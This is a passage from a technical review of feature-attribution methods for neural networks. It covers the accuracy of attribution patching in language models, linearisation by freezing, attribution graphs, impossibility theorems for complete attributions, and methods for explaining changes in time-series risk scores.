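Zhang and Wang presented the second-order correction as the only practical one for models of 8 billion parameters or more. They estimated that integrated gradients would need 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 25 days on one GPU for each task. But five second-order steps need as many backward passes per head as ten gradient samples. When the two methods were compared at those settings, they tied on seven of nine tasks, and the second-order method did better on the other two. Its advantage in large models must therefore come from computing one Hessian-vector product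 for all heads together, which mixes the heads' joint effects into their individual estimates.

Compared with spending the same time on exact patching of the largest estimates, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. Part of this gain may come from correcting rounding errors. Every exact effect is calculated by subtracting the same unpatched output, so a rounding error in that output shifts all the effects equally, and the median removes this shift. When Zhang and colleagues computed the reference outputs with higher precision, the gain in Gemma-2-9B fell from 17% to 10% on names, from 26% to 23% on facts and from 20% to 15% on verbs.

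Guided-AP's speed advantage also depends on the accuracy required. To reach an average error of 1% on names, exactly patching the neurons with the largest estimates took almost eight times as long as Guided-AP. On verbs, patching just 32 neurons reached 1% faster than Guided-AP did. Guided-AP did not reach 1% on facts.

### Errors that recur from prompt to prompt

In GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that if the first-order estimate for a component had a large error on some prompts of a task, it tended to have a similar error on others. They used this to correct estimates of the average effects of attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, averaged the errors for each head, and added these averages to the first-order estimates for 100 new prompts. On facts, this lowered the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%, although they had measured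 fewer than a fifth of the heads. Using the 1,600 exact measurements alone gave 6 to 15 times as much error as the corrected estimates.

On names, however, the correction made the averages for Qwen2.5-7B 52% worse. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its error on those prompts may not be typical. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias, but more of the measurements would go to heads that hardly matter. On verb agreement, Zhang and colleagues could not establish a gain for either model.

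Past errors can also help choose which heads to patch exactly on new prompts, using the size of each head's errors rather than their average. A head whose estimate is too high by 1 on half of the prompts and too low by 1 on the rest has an average error of zero, but patching it removes an error of 1 on every prompt. On names in Qwen3-8B, this method lowered the error by 12% compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates, for an analysis of 10,000 prompts with 16 exact measurements per prompt. On facts, it raised the error by 20%, because the heads with the largest estimates already included those with the worst errors.

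Both uses save time only in long analyses. Zhang and colleagues project that correcting average effects saves time overall after about 500 to 2,700 prompts in the settings where it helps. Choosing heads by past errors takes about 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to do so, with 16 measurements per prompt. Below these numbers, the time is better used for more exact patching.

### Results that did not carry over to another model

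In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared estimates with exact effects in two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched layers in the part of each model that generates the movements. They measured the output by the squared distance between the model's prediction and a demonstrated movement.

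The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects in one model, GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in the other, π0.5, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. The worst cases in π0.5 involved reversed directions. In four layers, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effects were clearly negative, reaching about −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.25.

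The cause is unclear. One possible explanation is that the instruction reaches the movement generator in different ways in the two models. Wulff and Cangelosi treat this as a hypothesis because the models also differ in other ways. Both models' outputs were measured by squared distance, which adds to the first-order error because it is a curved function even when the network is linear, but a shared measure doesn't by itself explain why the models differ. The result is a good reason to compare some estimates with exact effects in every new model, even if attribution patching has worked well elsewhere.

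### Making a model linear by freezing parts of it

One can also change the model itself, rather than correct the estimates, so that the input features' shares add up exactly. Much of a transformer's computation is multiplication by attention weights or normalisation factors. Fixing these weights and factors at their values for one prompt makes those parts of the network linear.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this for whole language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Many of their activation functions are also products, such as x times the sigmoid of x, so he freezes the sigmoid too. The output is then a sum with one term per input token. Each term is the token's embedding multiplied by a table of fixed slopes, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian. The sum matched the model's output with a relative error of about one millionth in 32-bit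 arithmetic and one thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic, while the ordinary slopes did not reproduce the output.

The worked example f(a, b) = a²b shows how little this exactness guarantees. At (2, 2), we can write it as ab × a and freeze ab at 4. The result, 4a, equals the correct output of 8 and attributes all of it to a. We can also write it as a² × b and freeze a² at 4. The result, 4b, also equals 8 but attributes all of it to b. If a then rises from 2 to 3, the true output rises to 18, while 4a rises only to 12 and 4b stays at 8. Even for a tiny change in a, the slope of 4a is half the true slope of 8. Despite his paper's title, Golden states that the match holds only at the input where he computed the slopes, not in the neighbourhood around it.

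Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use freezing to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrives at its next word. They first train a set of features to substitute for the model's layers of neurons. These features are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning, such as "say a word starting with D". Then, for a single prompt, they freeze the attention weights and the sizes in the normalisation layers, and add a correction for what the substitute fails to reproduce. On that prompt, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier features, input tokens and corrections.

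To test whether the graph also predicts the effects of changes, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed an activation in an 18-layer model and in its frozen substitute, and compared how later activations changed. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the true response, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 whatever the length of the substitute's response, so most of the error at this point comes from direction. Over more layers, the directions differed more and the lengths became badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes this, because the real model rescales an activation that has grown and the substitute does not.

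These tests are easier to pass because Ameisen and colleagues also froze the attention weights in the original model. In normal use, a change in an activation can shift attention to other positions, and the graphs leave this out. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", the graph for the next word shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that position because the word before it was also "Aunt".

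In a further test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured how much later features changed. The strength of the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Rank correlation measures only agreement in order, so the graphs are a reasonable source of hypotheses about which features matter, but not about how much the output would change.

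### When a first-order ranking is good enough

A ranking of heads can be mostly right even when the estimates behind it are too inaccurate to divide the output change into shares. For Gemma-2-2B on facts, attribution patching had a top-5 error of 52% but put about 86% of all pairs of heads in the right order (a Kendall correlation of 0.72). The lowest proportion of correctly ordered pairs in Zhang and Wang's tests was about 68%, for Pythia-410M on names. One second-order step hardly changed these overall rankings.

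Estimation errors do more damage when misplacing even one component matters. In GPT-2, the head L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4, counting from 0) detects repeated names and has the seventh-largest effect of 144 heads on the name task. Its exact effect is 0.765, but the first-order estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th. It is the only head missed when the estimates are used to select the top 15, 20 or 26 heads. One second-order step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3, so the check would have flagged it, but the error is 3.4 times the estimate, much more than expected from the score.

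First-order ranking is therefore well suited to choosing candidates for exact patching, if the list is long enough. In this example, finding the ten most important heads would have required patching at least 27 to include L4H11. A ranking is also more reliable after averaging over many prompts than on a single one. On average, the five heads with the largest estimates for a prompt included 78% to 88% of the true top five on names, but only 31% to 47% on facts.

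First-order estimates may need no correction for small components. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang estimated the effects of about 2,500 sparse-autoencoder features in each of two layers, and the estimates correlated with the exact effects at above 0.999. In Gemma-2-9B, the ten neurons with the largest effects were almost always among the roughly 256 with the largest estimates, so measuring the exact effects of only those 256 by patching was enough to find the top ten.

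Deciding exactly which connections belong to a circuit is harder. Zhang and Wang used a public benchmark that tests how well a selected circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. In five of six settings, taking five second-order steps produced better circuits than either plain attribution patching or a version of integrated gradients that moves all the input embeddings together. On the name task in Gemma-2-2B, however, integrated gradients recovered more of the model's performance, and plain attribution patching matched the model's behaviour more closely.

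## What can be concluded from shares that add up

Complete shares account only for the change from the start point to the end point. They don't predict the effect of any other change, even a small one. For example, suppose the function is x(1 − x) and x rises from 0 to 1. The output is 0 at both points, so every complete method has to give x, the only feature, a share of 0. But the slope at x = 1 is −1, and lowering x to 0.9 raises the output to 0.09. A share of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to x.

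The sign of a share can also mislead. When x rises from 0 to 0.75, the output rises by 0.1875, so x gets a positive share. But the slope at 0.75 is −0.5, so raising x further would lower the output. Every complete method gives x this same share, because x is the model's only feature and the shares must add up to the whole output change.

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that Ruishan Liu and colleagues read shares this way in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (2021), taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's overall result. A trial either applies a criterion or drops it, but even such an on/off feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the output. Suppose u and v both go from 0 to 1 in the function u − 2uv. Switching u raises the output by 1 if v is still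 0 and lowers it by 1 if v is already 1, so its Shapley value is 0. But resetting u to 0 at the end point, where both are 1, would raise the output from −1 to 0.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues turn the problem into a test. A user sees only the shares and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near the end point, for example that the output rises with a certain feature or that it falls. Two numbers measure how good the user's rule is. Specificity is the probability of a correct choice when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the same probability for the second. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the description. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. The main theorem is that for any complete and linear method, such as Shapley values or integrated gradients, the two numbers add up to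 at most 1 whatever rule the user follows. No rule can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. ("Linear" has its additive-function meaning here.)

The theorem assumes that the start point lies outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image or a row of zeros usually does. If there are many start points, some must lie outside it. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that follow either description inside the neighbourhood and continue piecewise linearly outside it, which ReLU networks can represent.

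The proof relies on choosing the model's values freely outside the range the user asks about. Suppose x goes from 0 to 1, and the question is whether the output rises or falls with x between 0.8 and 1.2. One model equals x in that range and the other equals 2 − x, so both give 1 at the end point. Let the first model fall from 1 at x = 0 to 0.8 at x = 0.8, and let the second rise from 1 to 1.2 over the same stretch. Both outputs are then also 1 at the start point, so x gets a share of 0 in both models. If both outputs were −4 at x = 0, both shares would be 5. A rule that uses only the shares must treat the two models alike, so any gain in accuracy on one is an equal loss on the other. Excluding steep models would not help, because the two models with shares of 0 never have a slope larger than 1 in size.

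Shares can mislead on average as well as in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues consider simple models such as ax² − x at the end point x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the start values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the share of x is 0.4a − 1, while the slope at the end point is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the rate always lies between 25% and 50% if the squares average between 0.5 and 1, but their proof also requires the start values to average zero, a condition they omit from the statement. A single start value of 0.8 meets the stated condition, yet the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

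### Why the gradient escapes for very small changes

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It depends only on the model's behavior right around the end point, so bending the model elsewhere doesn't change it. In the example with x and 2 − x, the slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −1, so the gradient distinguishes the two models. For any one smooth model, the gradient also describes sensitivity correctly when the change is small enough.

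How small the neighbourhood must be for the gradient to be reliable depends on the model. The function K(x − 1)² has a slope of 0 at x = 1 for every K, but if K is 1,000, raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 10. Bilodeau and colleagues state their result with one neighbourhood for a whole class of models, which is valid only if there is a limit on how curved the models in that class can be. With such a limit, they are right that the gradient becomes reliable as the neighbourhood shrinks, while complete shares still depend on a start point that may be far away.

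### Experiments on eight datasets

Training might produce only well-behaved models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tables of data (on wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three collections of small images. The classifiers' average test accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. For 20 test examples, the researchers moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. From these outputs, they determined whether raising the feature gives a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output varies more than in 80% of comparison cases. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone, with 40 different cut-offs.

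Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. The gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on the images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues show these results only as curves, without a summary number for each method.

Part of the failure on the direction question comes from how the test uses the shares. It predicts that raising a feature will increase the output if the feature's share is above the cut-off. For the linear model 2x with a start point of 0, the share at x = −1 is −2, although raising x raises the output. Dividing the share by the change in x (−1) would give the correct slope of 2, but the test doesn't do this. This sign problem may be why integrated gradients generally did better when the start point was each feature's minimum, since no feature can then be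 below its start value. The theorem still holds, because it covers every possible way of using the shares.

### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems concern the worst case over a rich class of models, so a fixed rule that is right about every model except one still scores zero. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how much the class matters. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions at other points more than the prediction itself does. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and Shapley values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the possible models have small slopes and little curvature, and Shapley values when the trees have limited depth. Any short local summary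 leaves too many complex models possible, so completeness is not the only source of the problem.

A limit on curvature also makes complete shares more useful. For a function of one feature, the share divided by the feature's change is the average slope over that change. If the slope never changes faster than C per unit, the slope at the end point differs from this average by at most C × change / 2. For x(1 − x), C is 2. When x goes from 0 to 1, the average slope is 0 and the margin is 1, so the sign of the end slope remains unknown. When x goes from 0.9 to 1, the share is −0.09 and the average slope is −0.9, with a margin of 0.1, so a small further increase in x would lower the output. But this works only for short changes, for which the first-order decomposition would be fairly accurate too.

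Conclusions about the data, as opposed to the model, are further limited when two features carry nearly the same information, because training can then produce equally good models that rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. ("Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that shares add up.) Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves the interchangeable features tied.

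A different reply is that the theorems test shares on something shares don't measure. For x(1 − x), a share of 0 correctly states how much of the output change came from x, and is wrong only as a prediction of what would happen near x = 1. This seems right, and it means the theorems are an objection to a common use of complete methods more than to the methods themselves.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs that matter for it. Suppose we want to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can raise the output by 0.01, for a model whose slope never exceeds 1. If it can, the output must be above its starting value across at least a fifth of that range. Running the model at eleven random points in the range then gives at least a 91% chance of detecting a rise.

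Testing every combination of features is much harder. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that when ten features vary together, about 20,000 runs give a more than 90% chance of finding a sensitive region. Their calculation leaves out regions in a corner of the range, which can be half as wide in every feature and would raise the number of runs needed to more than 20 million. Direct queries are therefore most practical for single features or for a specific proposed change, which takes only one run.

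### Explaining why a monitoring score moved

Some questions are about one past change. For example, a hospital model's regularly updated estimate of a patient's sepsis risk may fall from 90% to 50% as the patient improves, or rise from 10% to 50% as the patient gets worse. Shares of the current 50%, measured from a fixed starting point, do not show what has changed since the last estimate.

*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the difference between the two scores as the output to explain. The model's input is a window of recent measurements, and the windows for the two moments overlap. The paper defines a function that takes all the measurements in either window and returns the later score minus the earlier one, then applies 14 existing methods to it. If the method is complete, satisfies the linearity axiom and has a fixed start point, the score change splits into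 three parts: the contributions of new measurements, of old ones that have dropped out of the window, and of those in both windows, whose effect can change as they age. *DeltaSHAP*, by some of the same researchers, adapts Shapley values to the same problem.

Kim and colleagues also propose a path method called SWING, which replaces the usual start point of zeros with real past data:

1. Take two start points, the windows that end one step before each of the two moments.
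2. From each start point, follow the recorded windows to the earlier moment and, separately, to the later one. Compute integrated gradients along each path.
3. For each start point, subtract the shares for the earlier moment from those for the later moment.
4. Average the two results.

The score at the start point cancels in step 3, so the shares add up to the score change. Much of the path also cancels when we add up one sensor's shares over all the time steps, so the total equals ordinary integrated gradients along the recorded windows from the earlier moment to the later one. The additional paths affect only how SWING spreads that total over time.

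In intensive-care records, Kim and colleagues hid the 50 measurements with the largest shares one by one, replacing each with the value before it. The resulting changes in the explained difference added up to 0.024 for SWING and 0.013 for integrated gradients from zeros. The correlation between the shares and the measured effects was 0.40 for SWING, compared with 0.17 for integrated gradients and at most 0.28 for any other method.

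Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result in a follow-up study, *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*. They used SWING to explain changes in an anomaly score for simulated temperature readings from a data centre. The shares added up to the score change with an average error of about 0.0002, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 50 cases, the researchers then hid the readings with the largest shares, up to eight per case, and measured how much this shrank the score change.

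| Method | Average reduction in the score change |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, estimated from samples | 0.026 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.024 |
| LIME (fits a linear model to sampled outputs) | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients from the preceding window | 0.006 |
| SWING | −0.015 |

Hiding the readings that SWING ranked highest made the score change slightly larger on average. The 95% intervals for the differences show SWING below every method except integrated gradients from the preceding window. But the cases came from one trained network, the intervals were computed as if related cases were independent, and no method's own average was clearly above zero.

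Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from their choice of replacement values. A method has an advantage when its shares describe nearly the same change that the test makes. Kim and colleagues replaced hidden measurements with earlier ones, which resemble SWING's start points. Rajkumar and colleagues replaced them with zero, the average reading after normalisation, which is also the start point for the version of integrated gradients that did well in their test. They also used start windows five steps back, although Kim and colleagues had found that one step worked best overall.

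The follow-up's scoring also has a weakness. Suppose two sensors contribute 3 and −2 to a rise of 1, with no joint effect. Hiding the first leaves a change of −2, and hiding the second leaves a change of 3. Either step makes the change larger in size, so the scoring can give correct shares a negative score. The test is therefore weak evidence that SWING's shares are wrong. It does support Rajkumar and colleagues' narrower point that adding up correctly does not establish that shares predict the effect of hiding a reading.

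The main aim was to save computation by recalculating the shares only when the readings or the score moved unexpectedly, or when the last result was too old. The system recalculated them at about 8% of time steps in the temperature data. At the other steps, it displayed the previous shares and labelled them as old, because they added up to an earlier score change, not the current one.

The table matches common questions to methods and gives the answers for the worked example, f(a, b) = a²b, when (a, b) changes from (1, 1) to (2, 2).

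| Question | Method | Answer for the worked function |
|---|---|---|
| What would a small nudge do now? | Slopes at the end point, checked with one short step | The output rises by about 8 per unit of a, or 4 per unit of b |
| What made up this change? | Complete shares, reported with the joint effect | 4.5 for a and 2.5 for b (Shapley values), or 4.67 and 2.33 (integrated gradients), with a joint effect of 3 |
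| What would removing this feature do? | Choose a replacement value and run the model with it; inside a language model, use activation patching | Resetting a to 1 lowers the output by 6; resetting b to 1 lowers it by 4 |
| What would a particular new value do? | Run the model with that value | Raising a from 2 to 3 raises the output by 10 |
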